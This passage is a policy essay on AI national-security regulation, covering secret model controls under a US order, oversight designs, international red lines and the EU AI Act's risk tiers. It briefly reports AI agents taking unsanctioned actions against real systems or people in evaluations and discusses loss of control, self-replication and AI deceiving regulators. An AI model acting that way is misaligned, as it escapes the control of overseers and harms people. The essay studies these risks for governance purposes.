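An official who can delay one company's model can favour another's. The Center for American Progress imagines the government secretly making the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner", with early access to new models before an election, while refusing the Democrats. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family has invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but secrecy would make real corruption hard to detect and leave honest officials unable to rebut suspicion. Transformer's *Washington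 made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that because the administration already disliked Anthropic, outsiders could not easily tell whether the June controls were motivated by safety or by a grudge.

Conservatives and libertarians have similar fears. The Washington Examiner article *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* calls the secret criteria favouritism. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a regulatory choke point built with good intentions becomes a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

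Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a classified benchmark helps officials favor particular companies, but they think the security benefit outweighs this drawback. Their main concern is that, without a settled process, the government gets access to models through back channels and will improvise under pressure after a serious attack. They published this warning in May 2026. The controls on Anthropic followed less than three weeks later, before officials had finished the framework, which lends the warning some weight. Without a security category, a president can still use security powers, but may turn to older ones designed for something else.

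### Does catastrophe crowd out other harms?

Another objection is that focusing on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from existing harms such as discrimination, fraud and poor working conditions, which often affect marginalised people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this the "distraction argument". If this argument is right, a security category could make the neglect of these harms permanent.

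*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the argument into premises and finds it largely unsupported. One premise is that talk of extinction turns politicians' attention to future dangers. The paper's counterexample is that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. He signed a catastrophic-risk bill, SB 53, a year later, so California now has both kinds of law. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, but the paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about present harms might work on removing bias from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

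Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on the public. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, headlines about present harms or benefits, or, in the control group, no headlines. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which remained higher than concern about catastrophe. In the second experiment, however, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

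So public concern does not appear to be zero-sum, but an agency's resources are, because an investigator can't spend the same hour on two cases. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking papers on AI ethics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

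The three ethics conferences also grew as safety research overtook them. In Silva's counts, their papers rose from 138 to 459, and their share of the total rose from 2.0% to 2.3%. These counts don't rule out that safety research displaced ethics work elsewhere, such as in grants or government staff.

Silva's evidence about company policies may be more relevant to lawmakers. Most developers' safety frameworks require action if a model becomes too capable of helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or if humans might lose control of it. Most have no such requirement for discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks do cover it. If a law copied the risks that most frameworks cover, companies would have a legal reason to test models for hacking ability but not for racial bias.

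Separation would not necessarily make this distraction worse. A single AI regulator would have to divide its staff between preparing for a rare catastrophe and answering thousands of complaints. A separate security agency would let consumer investigators concentrate on complaints, though the two agencies would still compete for funding from the legislature. The distraction argument is a good reason to protect consumer enforcement, and a separate budget could be one way to do it.

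### Resilience as the alternative

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that catastrophic risks need special controls at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that society can govern AI much as it has governed earlier technologies. They recommend making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents (resilience) rather than trying to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands (nonproliferation). For the power grid, resilience would mean patching software and keeping backup systems.

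Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single choke point. The protection is gone once someone steals a model or a competitor publishes a similar one. In a commentary on the essay, Stephen Downes quotes their three objections to extraordinary intervention: it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, it limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal government.

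The first two objections apply to much of ordinary safety law. A government that licenses a chemical plant also acts on anticipated harm, and banks must check for money laundering by their customers, even though the banks are not laundering money themselves. The third objection is more specific to emergency powers and matches what has happened with Order 14409.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience needs action and investment from far more people than nonproliferation does. A government can restrict five developers much faster than it can make every small water company replace its software. They also warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well. A brief restriction on a model might therefore be useful to allow time for repairs.

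The dispute also depends on how fast AI changes. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, it may not be continuous with earlier inventions. If a model's abilities grow faster than defenders can respond, resilience will fall behind. But the same article suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway, because fast-moving attackers make it even more important not to slow down defenders. People who disagree about whether AI is "normal" can therefore agree on funding defences. The normal-technology view is also no argument against consumer law. A review in Jotwell notes that the view does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and labour displacement.

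### Fewer rules or stricter ones

Governments can also use security language to avoid regulating. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that this belief rests on three false assumptions. The first is that speed produces a lasting lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The second is that rules slow innovation, but clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that deregulation makes a country safer, but it also removes protections against cyberattacks and biological weapons, so all countries become less safe if they all reason this way.

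The first point is a little weaker than Abiri suggests. A short lead can be valuable if defenders use it well, and Order 14409 relies on this by offering trusted partners early access. But a lead of a few months is a poor reason to abandon safety rules for years. Some of the evidence on the second point comes from environmental law, where companies had longer to adjust than AI developers do.

Arnold (2025) draws a very different lesson from the same rivalry in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, arguing that the most capable models are strategic assets, more like nuclear facilities than commercial products. Arnold cites a report that found an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre, and argues that no company can defend itself alone against a foreign intelligence service. The proposal has three tiers. Low-risk models would stay unregulated apart from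 minimal disclosure. Intermediate-risk models would face safety evaluations and mandatory transparency, while the state protected sensitive material such as model weights. Developers of high-risk models would need government-audited data centres and staff with security clearances, and the models and the methods for building them would become state secrets.

Arnold has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, which makes the proposal harder to dismiss. The case for guarding weights is good, since a thief who copies them gets the whole model. Classifying the methods is riskier because outside researchers could no longer check how the most dangerous models work, and the government would gain great influence over who may work in the field. The government can also protect weights from spies without hiding its own rules, just as regulations on bank vaults are public even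 though the combinations are secret.

Abiri and Arnold disagree about the race with China, but both conclude that security calls for more regulation. A politician who cites national security as a reason for fewer safety rules needs a separate argument.

### Limits on a security power

Several designs are meant to keep a security regime fast and confidential while making it harder to abuse. Suppose officials learn that a new model can disable grid controllers, and they order its developer to suspend access that day.

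The order could go to a judge with access to the secret evidence. The United States has had a foreign-intelligence surveillance court since 1978. Its federal judges review classified applications, usually after hearing only the government's side. An AI case could be fairer because the developer already knows about the order, so its lawyers could get security clearances and argue against the evidence. Most judges would struggle to assess a hacking test, so they would need independent experts. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess models, because they don't depend on developers for money. Their dependence on government funding would make them better at correcting technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

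A sunset clause would end the order after, say, 30 days unless officials justified an extension. The clause can also cover the whole statute, which forces the legislature to reconsider it. But temporary powers often become routine, and an expiry date does little good if the people debating renewal lack the facts. For example, Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) states that Congress had to decide as early as 30 September whether to renew legal protections for GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. The public still had not seen the terms on which companies take part.

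A public summary would help with that. In the grid example, it could state that the model had passed a threshold for attacks on industrial systems, name the legal authority and give the expiry date, without describing the flaw. The Federation of American Scientists wants the standards agency NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners according to what an organisation does. A hospital network that was refused access could then at least see which criterion it had failed. The Center for American Progress would also require disclosure and allow a congressional override, whichever legal authority the president had used.

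Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, could check for patterns across cases, such as whether officials restrict some companies' models more often than others'. They can read classified files and report to Congress. However, the president can remove them, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. They would need stronger protection from removal to limit presidential favouritism.

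## Whether national security and global security are one category

Judges, expiry dates and inspectors can restrain a government at home, but they don't make it accountable to people in other countries, who may see the same AI system in the opposite way. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the leading Chinese models were about three to eight months behind the best American ones. American officials consider that lead an asset but would consider it a threat if China held it. By contrast, a model that nobody could control would be about equally dangerous in either country.

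This suggests testing a risk by imagining that a country owned its rival's system. A purely national risk would then become an advantage, while a global risk would stay roughly the same. Four cases combine the two kinds of risk in different ways.

| Case | National security | Global security | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen designed with AI help | Risk | Risk | Secrecy about the method, shared rules on access |
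| Chips diverted to a rival | Risk to one state, gain to the other | Little change | Denial |
| A state's own offensive cyber model | Asset | Risk | Secrecy protects the asset; disclosure and shared limits reduce the risk |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Risk | Risk, with no state as adversary | Disclosure and shared limits |

### Where the two overlap and where they conflict

Pathogens cross borders, so no government gains when a model helps someone design one, unless that government has a secret weapons programme. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Governments can keep dangerous details secret and still agree on common rules for screening DNA orders. They need common rules because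 a customer that suppliers in one country refuse can order from suppliers in another.

Chip diversion is the clearest example of a national security risk. If advanced chips reach a rival despite American export controls, the rival gains what the United States loses, but the world's total supply of chips stays the same. Global risk rises only if the rival is less careful or harder to monitor. The obvious remedy is to deny the rival chips, but that gives it no reason to cooperate. Chip monitoring could also support a shared limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments ban training runs above a compute threshold and monitor chips to verify compliance. Unlike export controls, which are aimed at the rival, this plan needs the rival to take part.

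National security and global security conflict when a state has its own AI model for cyberattacks. An intelligence agency that can break into a rival's power grid has a useful weapon, but to keep it working, the agency must hide the software flaws it exploits. This leaves everyone else who runs that software exposed. The weapon may also leak. In 2017, attackers used a leaked hacking tool from the US National Security Agency to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals and hit computers in about 150 countries.

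An example with invented numbers shows why states keep such weapons anyway. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to keep an offensive model. Keeping one raises the owner's payoff by 3 and lowers the rival's by 3. Each model kept might also leak, and that risk lowers both states' expected payoffs by 2. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B gives up its model | B keeps its model |
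|---|---|---|
| A gives up its model | 0, 0 | −5, +1 |
| A keeps its model | +1, −5 | −4, −4 |

A does better by keeping its model whether B gives its own up (+1 rather than 0) or keeps it (−4 rather than −5). The same is true for B, so both keep their models and get −4, when both would get 0 by giving them up. Other countries bear the risk of leaks and get nothing in return. But if the expected harm from a leak rises from 2 to 4, each state does better by giving up its model even if the other keeps one. In this example, national and global interests coincide once a state expects its own model to do it more harm than the advantage is worth.

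Loss of control is the extreme version of that situation. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. Smaller failures have since occurred. In ten evaluation runs, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026) calls uncontrolled AI a threat "that none of its members would choose".

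Denying the technology to a particular rival doesn't solve the problem when the threat doesn't come from a state. A government has reason to want its rival's laboratories to be safe, and it may gain by telling the rival how a safeguard failed, though a similar disclosure about a cyberweapon would be foolish. In practice, it is hard to share safety information without helping a rival, because a detailed incident report may also reveal how capable the model is. A government that trusts its own developers more than its rival's may also decide to race ahead, even though both would suffer from an accident.

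National and global security therefore overlap, but they aren't one category. A single agency could reasonably handle pathogens and loss of control as both national and global risks. But it would have a conflict of interest over offensive cyber models if it used them itself. The National Security Agency, whose director assigns the "covered" label under Order 14409, probably knows more about hacking than any other American agency, but it also has an interest in leaving some flaws unrepaired. Restricting access to models can also leave defenders worse off. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request. Such a limit hinders attackers, but it also delays defenders who are not on the list, including any abroad.

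### Why states exempt their own uses

Treaties and laws often leave out the uses where this conflict is sharpest. The EU's AI Act has a security exemption, and so does the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Article 3 sets out who must do what:

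- Public authorities, and companies acting for them, come fully under the convention.
- For other companies, each state must address the risks but may choose between the convention's own principles and "other appropriate measures".
- States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions.
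- Research on systems not yet available for use is outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- National defence is outside altogether.

States have several reasons for such exemptions. The convention requires transparency and oversight, but an intelligence agency can't tell a suspect that software is reading his messages. Governments also don't want foreigners deciding what their national interests are. As the example with two rivals shows, a state that restrains only itself gets the worst result. The exclusion of defence, however, follows from the Council of Europe's own Statute, as the European Commission (2025) points out in its proposal on the convention.

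The model that finds flaws in power-grid software shows the effect most clearly. If a ministry of energy uses it to check the national grid, the convention would normally apply. If an intelligence service uses it to search a foreign grid for flaws, the state need not apply the convention but should still respect human rights law. If the army does the same search, the convention does not apply, even though the risk to people who depend on the grid is the same as when the intelligence service does it.

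The convention also covers the other cases unevenly. A company whose model could help design a pathogen is subject to whatever measures its own state has chosen. Chip smuggling is essentially a trade matter, whereas the convention deals with what people do with AI systems. Loss of control could well begin in a laboratory, where the research exemption applies. But a test in which an agent attacks real computers might interfere with people's rights, in which case the convention would apply.

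The promise to respect human rights is easier to enforce against some states than others. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper from civil society groups, points out that states must ratify the European Convention on Human Rights before they can join the Council of Europe. People can therefore take a member's intelligence service to the human rights court in Strasbourg. The United States helped negotiate the AI convention but is not a member of the Council, so its promise cannot be enforced in that court.

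According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a summary of a study by Wade Hoxtell, the exemptions for national security and private companies will probably weaken the treaty, though the compromises also opened it to more countries. The United States and the European Commission dominated the talks. China took no part, so even a treaty without exemptions would not have bound both the United States and China, whose rivalry matters most.

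National law may fill some of the gap, but outsiders can't tell how much. Schwab and colleagues deliberately left defence and national security out of their survey of 20 jurisdictions. Governments often don't publish their rules in these fields, so a researcher who finds no rule can't tell whether it is secret or doesn't exist.

### How international documents classify the risks

Scientists and policy groups who write for several countries at once mostly avoid a national security category. This is unsurprising, since they would have to agree on whose security they meant. Three documents from 2026 sort the risks in different ways:

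| Document | Sorts risks by | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (February) | Cause | Malicious use | Malfunction |
| Federation of American Scientists briefing book (May) | Threat, vulnerability and consequence | The main worked example, under all three headings | A possible new global risk from AI systems themselves |
| World Internet Conference report (November) | Type of impact | Misuse and crime | Catastrophic and existential risk |

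The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to a common scientific reference. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated its advisers. The report sorts risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks". It puts AI-assisted fraud with biological weapons under malicious use, and misleading advice with loss of control under malfunctions, so consumer harms and security risks fall in the same classes. Systemic risks are effects of widespread use, such as job losses, and the report warns that the EU uses the term differently. The report's scope is closer to a separate category, however, because the 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition included. It makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't settle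 whether a law should exclude the same risks.

The Federation of American Scientists' briefing book *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, which accompanies a joint report with the Future of Life Institute, addresses American policymakers but treats national and global risks together. Its list of risks includes the danger that armed forces using AI will escalate a crisis, a risk that a state's own weapons create. The book borrows a method from national security analysis that breaks risk down into threat (who might act and why), vulnerability (where systems are weak) and consequence (how bad the results would be). The method works well for cyberattacks but less well for loss of control, where there may be no hostile actor whose motives an analyst can study. The book therefore advises policymakers to ask whether the relevant actor is a human or an autonomous system. It also recommends stricter,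 risk-tiered rules for the most capable systems, including security measures and incident reporting.

Chinese institutions led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference report that Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) coordinated with contributors from several continents. It groups cyberattacks with fraud under misuse and crime, puts failures of AI-dependent infrastructure in a separate class, and places threats to "strategic security" under catastrophic and existential risks. It excludes military uses, although it acknowledges that they are important, and defines frontier AI by capability, without a compute threshold. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which a national standards committee issued in September 2026, uses a different scheme. According to Qiao and colleagues, it divides risks into endogenous, application and derivative ones, or roughly those in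 the technology, in its use and in its wider effects.

Qiao and colleagues set priorities in a way that is more useful for lawmakers, ranking situations by urgency and by how widespread and reversible the consequences could be. Dangers that are urgent, widespread and hard to reverse call for testing before release and a way to shut the system down. Urgent but local harms call for a fast response, and slow, widespread ones for long-term monitoring. Two risks of the same type can fall into different groups, so labeling a risk "security" would not determine which duties apply.

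The United Nations' scientific panel on AI also groups security with other issues in its preliminary report, which lists "security, systems and environmental implications" as one of seven domains, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### Red lines

A global category can be defined more narrowly by listing what no one may do. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed five such "red lines" in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its makers or regulators about any of these abilities.

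The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN in September 2025, asks governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. The campaign argues that even rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. That shared interest is strong for pathogens and loss of control, but much weaker for diverted chips. The campaign's examples include AI control of nuclear launches, but also harms outside security, such as child sexual abuse material and chatbots that pass themselves off as human. Its criterion is whether a harm is intolerable everywhere, and some harms to individuals meet it.

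CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* says a treaty would need a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent oversight body. The list would be hard to write. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" (real help towards a biological weapon) identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. If a laboratory in one country counts a 10% improvement in novices' success as meaningful and a laboratory in another counts only a doubling, the same model could fail in the first country and pass in the second.

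The usual objection is that no world body could enforce the lines. Prabhakar and colleagues cite the refusal of the United States and Britain even to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit as a sign of how far apart governments are. Schwab and colleagues quote the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that sees control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. A shortage of technical ideas is not the main obstacle. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for verifying and enforcing international agreements, and one source lists up to a hundred measures.

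Supporters reply that countries could agree on the definition and leave enforcement to their own regulators. The Beijing scientists proposed a version of this in which each country would register its most powerful models and adopt the same requirements, and access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. Aviation and banking already combine common standards with national enforcement. *The Closing Window* takes a similar approach to compute limits, but adds international verification so that rivals can trust each other's compliance. Verification matters for any activity where countries can gain by cheating, as the two states with cyber models can.

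Schwab and colleagues agree that countries can close gaps in their own law before any international agreement. Their survey of the EU and 19 countries without a leading AI developer suggests that many gaps remain. They found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, of which 90 target a use, 24 a capability, and 13 a harmful outcome. Only one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. No prohibition specifies the level of capability at which it takes effect, and 56% don't specify who would detect a breach. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or similar body, but none of these has enforcement powers.

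Existing thresholds differ across jurisdictions. Korea uses the same compute figure as California, which is higher than the EU's, and also requires a model to be state of the art and to meet a severity test. The same model can therefore be presumed to pose a systemic risk in Europe but fall outside the equivalent class in Korea. Agreeing on a single compute threshold would be much easier than building a world regulator, though regulators would still have to update the threshold.

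National enforcement works best against a company that wants to sell its model abroad. A country without its own leading developer can bar that company from its market, but it can't inspect a foreign laboratory or stop a training run there. Losing foreign customers also doesn't matter to an intelligence agency that builds a model for its own use.

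## The European Union's risk tiers and security exemption

The EU has leverage over foreign developers that want access to its market, because the AI Act applies to any company that sells AI there, wherever it is based. The Act also treats two categories separately, by setting stricter rules for the most capable models and exempting national security uses.

### Tiers by use

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by use. Those in the top tier are banned. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the current bans, which include systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and software that infers employees' emotions without a medical or safety reason. The bans mostly protect individuals from companies, employers or the police, and none mentions weapons or infrastructure.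 The newest bans cover child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. The provider of a general image generator violates these only if the generator foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards.

In the high-risk tier, which includes hiring software and some medical devices, providers must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Before selling a system, they must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that it meets the Act's requirements. For most listed uses, including hiring, the provider does this check itself. Under *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a system that follows harmonised European standards is presumed to conform. Before using a high-risk system, public authorities must assess its effect on fundamental rights, as must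 companies that use one to judge creditworthiness or price insurance.

A third tier requires only transparency. A chatbot's provider must make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine, and people who publish deepfakes must label them. Most AI systems fall into the lowest tier. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that existing law applies to these systems and the Act adds no duties. A system can be in two tiers at once. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure applicants know it is a machine.

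### One class for public security and fundamental rights

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those with "systemic risk". To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build on the model.

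This definition puts a blackout and mass discrimination in one class. The harm stays local if one employer's screening tool rejects qualified applicants, but if thousands of employers use tools that inherit the same bias from a shared model, it spreads much as the harm from an attack on common grid software would.

Systemic risk matches neither national nor global security risk. Its definition mentions public security but not national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state. The definition also requires an impact on the EU market, so it would exclude a danger confined to Asia. That limit probably matters little, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen in Asia can do the same in Europe.

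Developers can argue that discrimination is not a systemic risk because such risks must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Small, old models discriminate too, whereas only a very capable model can carry out a sophisticated cyberattack on its own. A counterargument is that capable models are the ones that thousands of businesses adopt. The preamble supports this counterargument. According to the recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and they include harm to democratic processes.

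### How a model enters the class

The European Commission's text of Article 51 gives two routes into the class. Most models will enter through the compute threshold, for which Article 52 lays down a procedure:

1. The provider estimates how many operations it will use to train the model. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.
2. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will pass it. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the two weeks can begin before the training does.
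3. The provider may submit arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects those arguments.

The provider has the burden of proof, and objecting does not delay the heavier duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, those duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider.

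The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the model's size, its test results and how many people use it. The Act presumes a high market impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A popular model with mediocre hacking skills could therefore enter the class, although the classified American test would not flag it.

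A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class, excluding trade secrets. Under Order 14409, a developer has no published standard to argue against. The European procedure is evidence that a government can classify dangerous models in public, at least when the main criterion is compute, because attackers learn nothing from that criterion.

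### The extra duties and the Code of Practice

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their model has systemic risk. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) lists further duties for providers of such models. They must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders.

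The Act defines a "serious incident" involving an AI system broadly. One death qualifies, as does a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is far higher, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

These duties are general, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that companies can use to show compliance. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

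- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

Most governments would recognise three of these risks as security matters, and the list does not include discrimination. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act had already objected to an earlier draft. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they complained to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, that the draft made assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary". They called this dangerous and undemocratic, and wrote that it had never been the intention of the agreement.

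As a compromise, the final Code requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but lets them decide whether any such risk qualifies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four named risks, which suggests that the regulator interprets systemic risk more broadly than the Code's short list does.

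The dispute weakens a common argument for a single category, that grouping all large harms together ensures equal attention to each. The statute treats public security and fundamental rights alike, but the Code brought back a distinction between them. The experts had a practical reason, since developers already had tests for hacking and weapons knowledge, while a test for harm to democracy is much harder to write. But a separate law for fundamental rights would at least have made someone responsible for trying to develop such a test.

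Most large developers have signed the Code. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta has the same legal duties but must find another way to persuade the Commission that it meets them.

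### Two enforcement tracks

The two tracks have different regulators, though neither requires official permission before release in most cases.

| | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main enforcer | National market surveillance authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
| Before release | Conformity assessment and CE marking, usually registration | Notification, testing and risk assessment by the provider |
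| Strongest remedy | Ban or recall | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

For large companies, the higher of the two amounts applies in each case.

National authorities treat a high-risk system much like any other regulated product. Under *Article 83*, they can act when a system lacks the CE marking (the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules), registration or technical documentation. If the provider doesn't fix the problem, the authority must restrict the system or remove it from the market. These checks suit a screening tool with a known purpose, but they would be a poor way to investigate a model that might help someone build a weapon, because complete paperwork would reveal little about what the model can do.

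Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains that the Commission has exclusive powers over models. It can demand documents, and if they are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also ask for access through the model's programming interface and for source code. Article 93 allows it to request safeguards or a recall. If a provider offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make its promises binding, which may close the case.

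Before August 2026, the Commission had to rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. The Commission can now fine a company just for blocking an evaluation. Under Article 101, it must first show the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

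The two tracks overlap, because the AI Office also enforces the bans and transparency rules when one company provides both the model and the system built on it. In these cases, the regulator depends on who provides the model and the system rather than on the type of harm. If OpenAI failed to tell users of its chatbot that they were talking to a machine, the AI Office would handle the case. If a smaller firm did the same with a chatbot built on OpenAI's model, a national authority normally would.

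The EU AI Act's highest fines apply to banned practices, not to the most catastrophic risks. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives a maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading national authorities and assessment bodies. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay €1.4 billion for exploiting children's vulnerabilities, but at most €600 million for failing to assess whether its model helps people make pathogens. This ranking is defensible because the law never permits a banned practice, while a weak risk assessment may be an honest mistake. But it also shows that a stricter security tier need not carry higher penalties.

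Even the lower fine could change a firm's behaviour. In the earlier liability example, a firm lost $40 million a year by taking a precaution that would have benefited society. Suppose the law requires that precaution and the firm's turnover is $20 billion, making the maximum fine $600 million. The firm does better by complying if skipping the precaution carries more than a 1 in 15 chance of that fine each year. The firm could afford this fine, unlike the damages after a catastrophe. Whether the chance of a fine is that high depends on the regulator's staff, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* indicates that the team working on AI safety is small.

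### The military and national security exemption

The Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" regardless of who carries out the activity, so the exemption can cover a private contractor as well as an army. In the preamble, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* justifies the exemption by citing the treaty article that reserves national security to member states and noting that defence policy is subject to public international law.

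The word "exclusively" matters most for dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military purposes. The recital deals with several combinations:

- If police borrow target-recognition software from an army, the Act applies to the police use.
- If a company sells one system to both police and armed forces, it must comply with the Act, but the armed forces may use the system outside it.
- If an army buys a commercial system and uses it for defence, that use is exempt, while the Act still covers civilian customers.

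These rules work reasonably well when the user's purpose is clear, but in counter-terrorism it can be unclear. If police expect an attack and want to scan faces in a railway station in real time, the Act allows this only under national legislation and with approval from a court or independent authority. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. In an emergency they can start before requesting approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop at once and delete the results. If an intelligence service scans the same station exclusively for national security, none of these conditions applies.

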